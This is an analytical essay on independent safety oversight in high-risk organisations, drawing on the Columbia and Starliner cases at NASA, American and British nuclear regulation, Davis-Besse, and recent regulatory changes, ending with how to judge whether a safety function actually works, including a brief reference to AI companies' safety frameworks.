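Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of foam insulation broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through a hole and destroyed it, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department might have been able to take. They came from the group that reviewed launch film, a manager at the main shuttle contractor, and the engineers analysing the impact. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for pictures, but she did not ask those engineers. None of the managers reported a requirement,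 and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department.

Those engineers then learned they had to show a mandatory need for the pictures. They couldn't, because only pictures could have shown how bad the damage was. As on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

The Rogers Commission had been surprised by the absence of safety staff, but this time safety representatives attended the meetings of all the groups involved. The Board found that they were passive and asked few independent questions. It thought that safety staff in this structure had two poor options: approve the programme's analysis, or try to win an argument in a meeting against people who almost always had more information.

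It is uncertain whether pictures would have saved the crew. An analysis for the Board judged that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued them if NASA had understood the damage within about a week, though a rescue would have been difficult and risky. Paying safety officers independently would not have been enough to get the pictures. Safety officers also need the power to order a test or a measurement without first persuading the programme that it is necessary, which Boisjoly had also lacked and which the design of a safety function can easily omit.

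### What the Board proposed and what NASA built

The Board wanted to take control of technical requirements away from the shuttle's managers. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board quoted by Warwick, explained, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In its report, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Board called for an independent technical authority with "complete control" over specifications, requirements and any waivers. Headquarters would fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's central safety office would get line authority over safety staff at every level.

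The Board did not trust NASA to do this by itself, perhaps because of what had happened in 1986. It asked for a detailed plan before the shuttle flew again, and for annual reports to Congress on how NASA was carrying it out.

NASA had already announced the **NASA Engineering and Safety Center** in July 2003, a month before the Board's report came out. The centre is based at Langley in Virginia and runs independent tests and analyses for programmes across the agency. It has its own budget, and anyone at NASA can ask it to look at a problem. It can provide the kind of evidence Columbia's engineers needed, but it only makes recommendations, so somebody else has to decide whether to stop.

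The technical authority took longer to establish. NASA first gave named specialists, known as warrant holders, control over technical standards in their fields. In 2006 it replaced them with something close to the present system, in which authority passes from the Administrator through senior officials at headquarters and the centres to engineers and safety officers assigned to each programme. They attend the programme's meetings every day but don't depend on it for funding.

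This is a weaker version of the Board's proposal. Technical officials control many requirements and must agree before a programme takes certain risks, but the programme manager still accepts the risk. NASA's reasoning is defensible, since a manager who could blame a separate office for every technical decision might stop worrying about safety, but the manager is also responsible for meeting the launch date.

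### Who can waive, accept and object

NASA's directive NPR 7120.5F sets the rules for its spaceflight programmes. Suppose a programme wants to fly a capsule whose thrusters may get hotter than they did in tests, although a requirement forbids it.

1. **The waiver.** The programme asks for relief in writing, with its reasons and an assessment of the added risk. The office that owns the requirement decides, unless it has delegated that power. A manager can therefore relax a rule that the programme made for itself, but not one that belongs to the technical authority.

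2. **The risk.** If some danger remains, the engineering, safety or medical authorities concerned must concur on the technical merits. The safety authority must also agree that any risk to people or valuable hardware is acceptable. The astronauts, or someone who officially speaks for them, must consent to taking the risk. Only then can the programme manager formally accept it.

3. **The dissent.** Someone who disagrees has three options: to go along with the decision, to record the disagreement but support the decision anyway, or to file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, for each level of management that hears the appeal.

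These rules would have changed the Challenger decision in at least two ways. The astronauts, or their representative, would have had to hear about the O-rings and agree to fly. Boisjoly could have put his objection in writing and taken it above the managers at Thiokol and Marshall, although an engineer at a contractor might still have hesitated.

One weak point in the rules is that a manager who disagrees with a technical authority may go ahead "at risk" while the dispute moves upwards, as long as the next level knows. That is sensible for a design that engineers can change later, but a launch can't be undone. A company that copies this rule should exclude irreversible steps.

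The other weak point is the Administrator, who sits at the top of both chains, making the final decision on dissents while also being responsible for getting missions launched. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that the current Administrator, Jared Isaacman, is determined to land astronauts on the Moon before January 2029 and before China does. An engineer whose objection would delay that landing would be appealing to someone determined to meet that date.

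### Starliner: accepting the risk

In June 2024 two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule built and owned by Boeing. NASA was buying transport under a fixed-price contract, as it does from SpaceX. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and the crew temporarily could not fully control its movement. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After weeks of tests, NASA sent the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX the following March.

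NASA published its own investigation in February 2026, which The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes as a 312-page report based partly on 66 interviews. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew. Before the first of these, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might face more heat than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, and the investigators concluded that the agency had mischaracterised how serious the danger was.

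A second flaw went unnoticed for longer, until preparations for the crewed flight, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). NASA required the capsule to be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system, but Boeing's design had never met this requirement.

Adding signatures to a risk decision does little good if everyone who signs relies on the same inadequate information. The investigation named NASA's hands-off approach to Boeing's design work as one of three root causes. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a separate report by NASA's Office of Inspector General, found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing and had not used even its limited contractual right to see data from the company's flight simulator. Officials could not judge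 parts of the capsule they knew too little about, even if they were independent of the programme.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reached a similar conclusion. Congress set it up in 1968, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, to advise NASA's Administrator on safety. In its 2025 annual report, summarised in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel argued that the contract had kept NASA from vigorously asserting its responsibility for the crew. It recommended that future contracts give NASA's engineers as much visibility as their responsibility for the risk requires.

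### Starliner: the argument over the return

Schedule pressure built for years before the flight. Over five years, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. Isaacman said witnesses routinely believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. NASA also wanted two companies able to carry its astronauts, and has admitted letting this goal influence engineering decisions during and after the mission.

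While the capsule was docked, engineers and managers argued all summer about whether it could safely bring the crew home. Some of the people interviewed felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One said that opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings. Steve Stich, the programme manager, had told reporters in 2024 that he would not call it a yelling kind of meeting (The Space Review, *Whither Starliner?*, 2024). Stich and the interviewees may have had different meetings in mind, but an investigator's confidential interview is usually a better source on this than a press briefing. Roberto (2026), who had co-written an analysis of the Columbia disaster, saw many of the same difficulties with dissent in the Starliner case.

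The formal dissent process seems to have had little part in this. When reporters asked about rumours of dissents in August 2024, officials replied that NASA had not yet reached a position to dissent from. That was technically correct, but it shows a gap in the procedure. Engineers can formally dissent only from a decision, and for most of the summer there was just a growing impression that managers favoured one. People who objected had to keep arguing in meetings, and they went to all of them because there was no published agenda and any meeting might have been the one that mattered.

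It was also unclear who was in charge. NASA's rules allow it to declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during a flight, which would have made the safety office responsible for investigating, but nobody did so. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the advisory panel, said this left risk ownership and decision-making authority unclear for an excessive time (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and the NASA Office of Inspector General partly blamed ambiguous rules. The panel wants a rule requiring NASA to make a declaration promptly after any event that threatens a crew. Such a rule is a good idea for any safety function, because managers tend to wait before declaring that their own project is in trouble.

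Despite all this, NASA's leaders decided on 24 August that the astronauts would not return in Starliner, although Boeing had declared its confidence in the capsule. Officials said the decision was unanimous. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, explained that the agency did not know how much it could use the thrusters before they gave trouble. Missing data, which had counted against the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch in 1986, was now a reason not to put a crew on board. The capsule landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control that axis, and a crew would have died if that one had failed too.

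NASA's system therefore performed badly before the launch and rather better at the end. The improvement was partly luck. The crew had a safe place to wait and another company's capsule to bring them home, so caution mainly meant delay, expense and embarrassment for NASA. Isaacman held leaders up to and including Bill Nelson, the Administrator at the time, responsible for failing to step in during the dispute. Although a new agency head has an obvious reason to blame the last one, the dissent procedure ends with the Administrator, so it matters a good deal if that person stays out of a dispute this large.

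### Cuts and reorganisation in 2025 and 2026

NASA began 2025 with more than 18,000 civil servants. Flying's *More Than 4,000 Personnel to Leave NASA* (2025) reported that about 3,870 had taken offers to leave voluntarily and another 500 were expected to leave through normal turnover, reducing the workforce to about 14,000. The advisory panel later projected roughly 15,000 for the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960. On either figure, NASA lost people faster than it could train replacements.

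At a staff meeting on 25 June 2025, NASA's leaders suggested changes to the technical authority. The following month, 287 scientists and current and former NASA employees signed Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*. It opposed any change to the technical authority made for reasons other than safety and mission assurance, and complained of a "culture of organizational silence". At least 55 of the named signatories were current employees, and another 156 people signed anonymously, according to Wattles's *In scathing letter, NASA workers rebuke ‘rapid and wasteful changes’ at agency*.

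NASA replied that it had designed the reductions to protect safety-critical roles and would never compromise on safety, according to NNPA's *"Voyager Declaration" Warns NASA Missions at Risk from Budget Ax*. But the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, found in *2025 Workforce losses at every NASA center* that NASA had approved departures seemingly without regard to skills or the agency's needs.

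Neither side has proved its case about the technical authority itself. The staffing totals cover everyone at NASA and don't show how many of those who left had been checking other people's work. The declaration responded to proposals, so it is evidence of what some staff feared. More than half the signatories withheld their names, which is still a bad sign because a formal dissent requires the objector to come forward.

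The evidence is firmer for one centre, Goddard in Maryland, which builds and runs scientific spacecraft. Congress ordered an independent study of the cuts there, and the National Academies presented it on 4 December (*Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*, 2026). *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reports that losing staff and rapidly closing facilities have compromised Goddard's ability to manage future missions safely and successfully.

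The largest change to the structure came in May 2026, when Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator and top civil servant, also became its chief engineer, the head of the engineering side of the technical authority. NASA's centre directors still report to him. The directorates that run the missions now report to Isaacman, according to *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*. NASA argues that the arrangement strengthens its technical backbone and ensures autonomy in critical engineering decisions.

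That argument has some merit. The chief engineer now ranks far higher than before, and he doesn't judge programmes he manages, because the missions report to somebody else. But he has two very large jobs, and the one that involves budgets, buildings and staffing at every centre may take up most of his time. Combining the posts may also remove a step from the appeals process, since an engineer who fails to convince the chief engineer can no longer appeal to the associate administrator. Much will depend on the deputy. In October NASA (2026) named the astronaut Christina Koch acting deputy chief engineer from 1 November, after a retirement. She has flown around the Moon on one of the agency's newest spacecraft, but her appointment is temporary, and the post now needs a strong permanent holder.

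NASA is also trying to reverse some of the damage. Isaacman plans to turn contractors' jobs into civil service posts to rebuild the agency's engineering skills. The advisory panel had concluded that Artemis III, planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972, could not be done with acceptable safety margins, and NASA changed it into a test flight in Earth orbit. Isaacman suggested that the changes had been under discussion for some time, so they were not due only to the panel.

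By October 2026 the panel was praising him for many positive changes but worried about Artemis IV, which is now due to make the landing. NASA requires one uncrewed test, in which the lander must touch down and restart an engine. It does not require the lander to take off and return to lunar orbit, which the astronauts will have to do to get home. The panel said it would recommend that NASA reconsider the plan. It can only advise, and NASA's technical officials will have to decide whether to agree to the risk.

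### Separate funding or closer knowledge

NASA's experience supports making safety checkers financially independent of a programme while keeping them close to its work, but the two are hard to combine. The Columbia accident showed the danger of letting a programme pay the people who check it, and Starliner showed that checkers can do little when they are too far from the work to know what is wrong. Specialists who sit with a programme may come to share its assumptions, as Marshall's engineers did with the eroded O-rings, while outsiders tend to arrive late and know less than the people they are questioning.

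An organisation can decide where its safety specialists work separately from who pays them. NASA's technical authority puts specialists inside the programme and pays them from outside it, which is probably the best arrangement for most organisations. HBOS also put risk staff inside its divisions, but the divisions paid them. The specialists should also have a career outside the programme, with promotions decided by their own profession, and should change projects every few years so that they don't get too used to one project's faults.

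Staff embedded in a programme need somewhere to send questions that its managers would rather not ask. At NASA they can go to the Engineering and Safety Center, which works only because it can pay for tests without a programme manager's approval. An organisation with five or six safety specialists can't properly staff both an embedded group and a separate centre. It would do better to embed nearly all of them, pay them centrally, and set aside a fixed budget that they can spend on outside experts without the project's approval.

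## Backing the function with law and inspection: nuclear power

NASA wrote the rules for its technical authority and can rewrite them. A company that runs an American nuclear plant must, under its licence, employ people who check the quality of safety-related work and give them some independence from the managers trying to finish that work on time. Unlike NASA, it cannot weaken these arrangements without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors.

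### Three kinds of independence

People in the nuclear industry use "independence" for three separations. The first is between quality or safety staff and production managers. An inspector who rejects a weld should not report to the manager who will miss a deadline because the weld must be redone.

Another is between a company's oversight team and the plant it watches. A plant director may sincerely believe the plant is in good shape, and the plant's quality staff may have worked there long enough to agree. The company's board needs to hear from people who know the plant but whose careers don't depend on it.

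The last separation is between the regulator and the industry, including any part of government that promotes nuclear power. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. Congress split it up, partly because critics doubted that one agency could do both, and gave the regulatory half to the new NRC. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, requires every country that joins to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

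The treaty carries no penalties. Governments report on their own compliance and question one another at review meetings. When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, Japan had long been a party to the treaty, but its nuclear safety agency was still part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

### What Criterion I requires

The main American rule on internal checkers is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission added it in 1970, after incidents and near misses had shown a need for formal programmes to prevent errors in design and construction, according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026. It covers quality assurance, the planned checks that give people confidence that a part will work when they need it. The first of its 18 criteria deals with organisation,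 and it has seven elements:

- The company may hire contractors to run the quality programme, but it remains responsible for the result.
- It must set out in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety-related equipment.
- Quality staff have two tasks. They make sure that a suitable programme exists and that people follow it, and they verify the work itself by checking, auditing and inspecting.
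- They must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, to propose or provide solutions, and to verify that someone has carried the solutions out. HBOS's central risk staff lacked this last power over the bank's Australian business.
- They must report to a level of management high enough to give them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".
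- The company may choose its own structure, since plants differ in size and location, as long as the structure provides the required authority and freedom.
- Whatever the structure, the person responsible for quality at each site must have direct access to the managers needed to do the job.

Suppose a replacement pump arrives without its test records a week before a reactor is due to restart, and each day of delay may cost the company about a million dollars. The quality inspector wants to wait for the records, but the outage manager wants to install the pump without them. Under Criterion I, the inspector should report to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the restart date.

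The word "sufficient" is a compromise. It leaves room for argument, but nobody inside a company is wholly independent of its costs. The criterion requires access to management but does not mention the board. Nor does it specify who sets the quality manager's pay or can dismiss them, which the later guidelines for banks cover in detail. It also includes no explicit authority to stop work, though companies often add this themselves. The quality programme for Fermi 3, a proposed reactor in Michigan, gives quality staff and inspectors the authority and responsibility to stop work that breaks approved procedures or may endanger safety, even at a supplier's factory.

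Once the NRC has accepted a programme, following it is a condition of the licence. A company needs the agency's approval before it can reduce its commitments, according to the NRC's *Item I.F.1*. Washington Mutual's managers could stop sending board papers to their risk officer without asking anyone, but a nuclear operator that cut off its quality manager in a similar way would risk breaching the conditions of its licence.

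The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which about half of a reactor's core melted, revealed that several systems important to safety were not on the plant's quality assurance list. As a result, nobody had designed or maintained them to a standard that matched their importance. The NRC considered 11 changes, including larger quality staffs, clearer rules on what level of management they report to, and even making quality inspectors agents of the government.

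It adopted four of them in 1981 but gave the rest low priority. The NRC staff reasoned that good managers would hardly need more detailed criteria, and that at companies that carried on as usual, the changes might be "more cosmetic than real" and the new quality department a "paper tiger". Meyer and Rowan described the same problem of formal structures that have little effect on the actual work. A study for Congress similarly traced the major quality problems in construction to utility managers who could not or did not control their projects, and also faulted the agency for not screening them properly, according to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*.

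### Protecting employees who raise concerns

Another section of the same regulations, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids nuclear companies to punish employees for reporting a possible violation to the employer or the NRC, for refusing to take part in one, or for testifying about it. Punishment includes changes to pay and working conditions as well as dismissal. The rule also covers contractors and subcontractors, so a similar rule in spaceflight would have applied to Roger Boisjoly's employer, Thiokol, which was a NASA contractor.

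The employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate them and pay lost wages and compensation. The employee must show that raising the concern contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. Separately, the NRC can fine the company or act against its licence. Companies may not use a settlement to stop someone from talking to the NRC.

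Under this rule, HBOS would have had to prove that it would have abolished Paul Moore's job even without his warnings. A report from its own auditor might not have been enough. But the protection comes after the employer has acted, and a case can take years. During that time, the objector may have no income, and the plant may have nobody raising the concern. Companies can also still dismiss people for poor work, so they and their employees still argue about motive.

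### Inspectors with an office at the plant

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own staff, called resident inspectors, at nuclear plants. According to an agency fact sheet, each operating plant now has two, and their work is part of a programme of more targeted inspections (NRC). The operator must give them an office and let them go wherever a regular employee can. The operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

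Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) walk around the plant, sit in on meetings and read the operator's internal reports of problems. The NRC pays them and moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too attached to one. They have the daily knowledge that NASA's safety staff lacked on Starliner, and they don't depend on the plant for money. Some people have proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies for similar reasons.

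Resident inspection works only if the offices are staffed. According to an NRC self-assessment, seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, although continuity had improved on previous years. Inspectors are also generalists who see a small sample of the work at a very large plant, so they depend heavily on what the operator's staff have noticed and written down.

### The safety engineering groups after Three Mile Island

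The Three Mile Island accident followed a similar incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the mistake in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in early 1978 that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company had not sent any by March 1979, when the crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

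The NRC wanted somebody at each new plant to have time to learn from such events. In 1980 it told companies applying for operating licences to set up an **independent safety engineering group**. Each group needed at least five full-time engineers, who worked at the plant but reported to a senior technical official at headquarters who was not in the chain of command for power production. They reviewed operating problems at their own plant and others, watched maintenance and operations, and advised the company's management on improvements. They could not be responsible for signing off work, because that would have involved them in the operation they were supposed to examine. NASA adopted a similar arrangement much later.

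*Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) examined how plants carried out the changes to safety review that the NRC introduced after the accident. Some plants followed the agency's instructions exactly, while others kept more control and adapted the changes to their own organisation. Those that followed the instructions exactly tended to have worse safety records afterwards.

Marcus's explanation is that the managers who have to make a change work are more likely to use it if they helped to design it. Adapting a requirement also makes them think about what it is for. If they only copy the wording, they can satisfy the inspector with five engineers, an office and a reporting line, and then ignore what the engineers write.

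Plants that already had poor records were also more likely to take the literal approach, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Marcus described one cycle in which plants with poor records had little freedom, complied without enthusiasm and continued to do badly, and another in which plants with good records kept their freedom and continued to do well. Capable managers could produce both the adaptation and the good record, so giving a badly run plant more freedom might just let it do less. The study supports letting companies adapt the form of a safety function, but only if an inspector checks that the adapted version still works.

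In the 1990s the NRC shortened the detailed technical requirements attached to licences and let operators move the rules on these groups into their quality programmes. Many operators then merged the groups with other departments or abolished them. If Marcus was right, some of these groups contributed little. But the companies that regarded their groups as a formality were also the most likely to get rid of them, so the change probably removed good critics along with idle ones.

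### Davis-Besse: a hole in the reactor

Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 precursor, came close to a much worse accident 25 years later. The plant had the internal checks that its licence required: a quality assurance department, a review board at the plant, another for the company, and a system for recording and correcting problems. It also had resident inspectors. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found that acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick was holding back water at around 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

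The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. For several years the water had leaked through cracks in a tube that passed through the lid. As the water boiled away, the acid became concentrated and corroded the ordinary steel underneath.

The internal reviewers had seen the evidence and misjudged it. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, rust-coloured deposits covered part of the reactor lid. Workers washed off what they could and left the rest. Quality auditors then praised the engineers for persisting until the lid was thoroughly clean. The auditors had accepted the engineering department's account of its own work, although Criterion I makes verifying such accounts a central task of quality staff. The review boards did not press the matter.

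The company, FirstEnergy, had many other signs of trouble. Rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors so often that by 2001 staff were sometimes changing them every day or two. Boric acid coated the building's air coolers, which staff had to clean repeatedly. Staff treated these as separate maintenance nuisances. Engineers first proposed cutting larger openings in the structure above the lid in 1990, so that people could inspect and clean the lid, but managers kept putting the work off.

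FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum that regulations required. It also found that the bonus scheme for senior managers rewarded production more than safety. HBOS's divisional risk officers faced a similar incentive.

The regulator, the NRC, also missed the corrosion and then delayed the inspection that revealed it. It regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and concentrated on worse plants in the region. For about a year in the late 1990s, the site had only one resident inspector. Inspectors knew about the problems with the filters and air coolers but did not connect them with the lid.

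In August 2001, after other plants found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators about theirs. Its staff wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect by the end of the year, and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its scheduled shutdown at the end of March. The NRC and FirstEnergy compromised on 16 February 2002.

The NRC's inspector general, an internal investigator with a separate legal status, concluded that the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal test was reasonable assurance of safety. The engineers on the Challenger teleconference had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, disputed the findings. The staff had also relied on letters in which FirstEnergy misrepresented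 its past inspections of the lid, and the NRC's questions did lead to the discovery, though late.

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over the false statements. Repairs and replacement power cost much more. The layers failed together because each relied on the one below it. The auditors believed the engineers, the boards believed the auditors, and the NRC believed the company. One person with a camera and the authority to inspect the whole lid could have found the deposits and had workers remove them. Organisations that count their layers of defence should also count how many include direct inspection of the equipment.

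### Internal regulators in Britain and at TEPCO

British operators employ what they call internal regulators, who treat their own company much as an outside inspector would. They inspect sites, assess proposed changes before they go ahead, and can take a disagreement to the company's most senior managers or its board. Guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, separates this work from that of safety advisers who help managers prepare proposals.

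British law leaves the structure largely to the company but attaches standard conditions to every site licence. Two of them give internal critics unusually practical support. Condition 13 requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee and seek its advice on important matters. Managers can still reject any of that advice, but the operator must tell ONR that it intends to do so and give its reasons. Condition 36 requires the operator to keep adequate staff and money for safety and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety, including changes to the safety department itself.

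A similar rule would have changed the risk officers' position at the banks that failed in 2008. They would have had no veto, so managers would still have been responsible for the decision. But managers would have had to write down why they disagreed, and someone with legal power over them would have read it. The weakness of such a rule is that a regulator may come to rely on a good internal team and stop checking for itself, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

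TEPCO borrowed from this British practice after the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far above its defences, but managers had asked for more research instead of building protection. TEPCO put its new Nuclear Safety Oversight Office directly under the board. The office's first head, John Crofts, was a former safety director of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and had no career at TEPCO to protect.

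The office reported to the board, which Criterion I does not mention, so it was more independent of the plant than Criterion I requires. But it came out of TEPCO's own reform plan, and a company can abandon its own plan more easily than a licence condition. Its record is also mixed. In 2021 Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki Kariwa, the plant TEPCO most wanted to restart, after finding broken intrusion detectors and an employee who had used a colleague's pass to enter a control room. The ban lasted until the end of 2023. These security lapses may have fallen outside the office's main work, but they had the kind of cause that an oversight team exists to notice. The regulator, which Japan had created in 2012 and which was independent of the economy ministry, was able to stop the restart.

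### The American regulator since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise all its regulations, reorganise itself and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Three weeks later he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had given no cause. American nuclear regulators may now lack the protection from dismissal that the bank guidelines recommend for chief risk officers.

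The NRC's aims have also shifted. In January 2025, at Congress's request, it adopted a revised mission statement that keeps safety and security but adds the agency's role in enabling nuclear technology (NRC, 2026). In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC said it had considered how more nuclear power would benefit the economy and national security. The agency can weigh these benefits without promoting nuclear power, but it is moving closer to the combination of regulation and promotion that Congress split up in the 1970s.

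Several of the changes affect the checks described above.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved the largest revision of reactor oversight since 2000, which cuts effort on safety inspections by about 38 per cent and on security inspections by 50 per cent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Resident inspectors will remain at the plants. By 2028, plant operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while the NRC observes (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)).

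One of the less noticed cuts is to the team inspection of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, which Davis-Besse failed to do. The commissioners kept the inspection, but only every three years, with two inspectors instead of four and covering one subject instead of four. Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* puts the effort at 35 hours a year, or about 105 hours per inspection.

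The NRC has proposed Appendix T, which draws on international standards and would be a voluntary alternative to the quality assurance rules in Appendix B. A company could use it only to repeat a design that has already been built and operated, without changing the relevant equipment. The people who assess the quality assurance programme would still need enough authority and independence from their management, but the NRC might stop overseeing suppliers. The rule is not due to become final until February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026)), so Appendix B still applies.

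A rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised in October 2026 lets companies support a licence application with test data and analyses from demonstration reactors run by the Energy Department or the Department of War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).

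In November the NRC announced a rule that limits the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel created by law, to safety-significant matters such as novel designs. The panel's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

One argument for these reforms is that Appendix B has had no substantive update since 1970. It does not explicitly cover software, and many suppliers outside the nuclear industry don't know how to apply it. The NRC expects its July proposal as a whole to save the agency and industry $1.86 billion. The reforms have also coincided with faster decisions, such as a licence renewal for the Robinson plant in under 12 months and the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades.

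Delay also makes people less safe if they burn coal while they wait for a reactor. On inspections, the agency argues that some areas took a great deal of effort and produced very few findings (NRC). *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called the proposals a clear response to Congress and the president that would keep oversight effective.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had nothing to gain from weaker rules, gave this case qualified support. Its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) found that Appendix T would serve the same purpose as Appendix B, and even suggested considering it for first-of-a-kind plants. But the committee warned that making such broad changes so fast could introduce contradictions between them, and that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses.

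Critics worry most about independence. NIRS (2026), a campaign group that opposes nuclear power, and allied groups argued that the rule on demonstration reactors would import the Energy Department's "promotional bias". The Energy Department does promote nuclear power, so the concern bears directly on Article 8, although the NRC still makes the final decision on each licence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, backed the aim of the rule but also said that the NRC must preserve its independence and visibly reinforce it. The NRC has faced political pressure before. In the mid-1990s, after complaints from the industry, its overseers in Congress demanded that it give operators more latitude, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026).

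Few findings are a weaker reason to cut inspections than they seem. An inspection may find little because it is unnecessary, or because the operator knows that somebody will check. The NRC justifies the cuts partly by the industry's consistently strong performance, but it also thought well of Davis-Besse until March 2002. A commissioner who approved the cuts wrote that "the devil will be in the details" (NRC). That is fair, since a smaller programme aimed at the right equipment could be better than a large one in which inspectors mostly read paperwork.

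Making these changes together is harder to defend than making any one of them alone. The NRC is reducing its inspections, its oversight of some suppliers and its use of outside experts within about two years, while the president presses it to move faster. If it had changed one layer at a time, it could have learned from the results while relying on the others. For now, a quality manager at an American plant can still cite Appendix B when the schedule conflicts with safety, but inspectors will have less time to check whether the plant responded to the concern.

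## Telling an effective safety function from a ceremonial one

Davis-Besse had every internal check its licence required, so an assessor who read only its organisation chart would have passed it. American prosecutors face a similar problem when a company accused of a crime points to its compliance department, the staff who are supposed to keep it within the law. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough money and power, and works in practice.

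Anyone assessing a safety function, such as a director, a regulator or a candidate for the top safety job, can ask the same questions. Reading about the powers the function has on paper takes an afternoon, but a company can easily make those look good. The later steps take longer and require internal records and private interviews.

### Read the written powers

The assessor should look for the rule on who can stop which activities, what evidence they need, and who can reverse the decision. A good rule lets an outsider predict what the company will do. For example, it might require a pause after a particular test result and let only the independent directors lift the pause.

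Many rules are vaguer than that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

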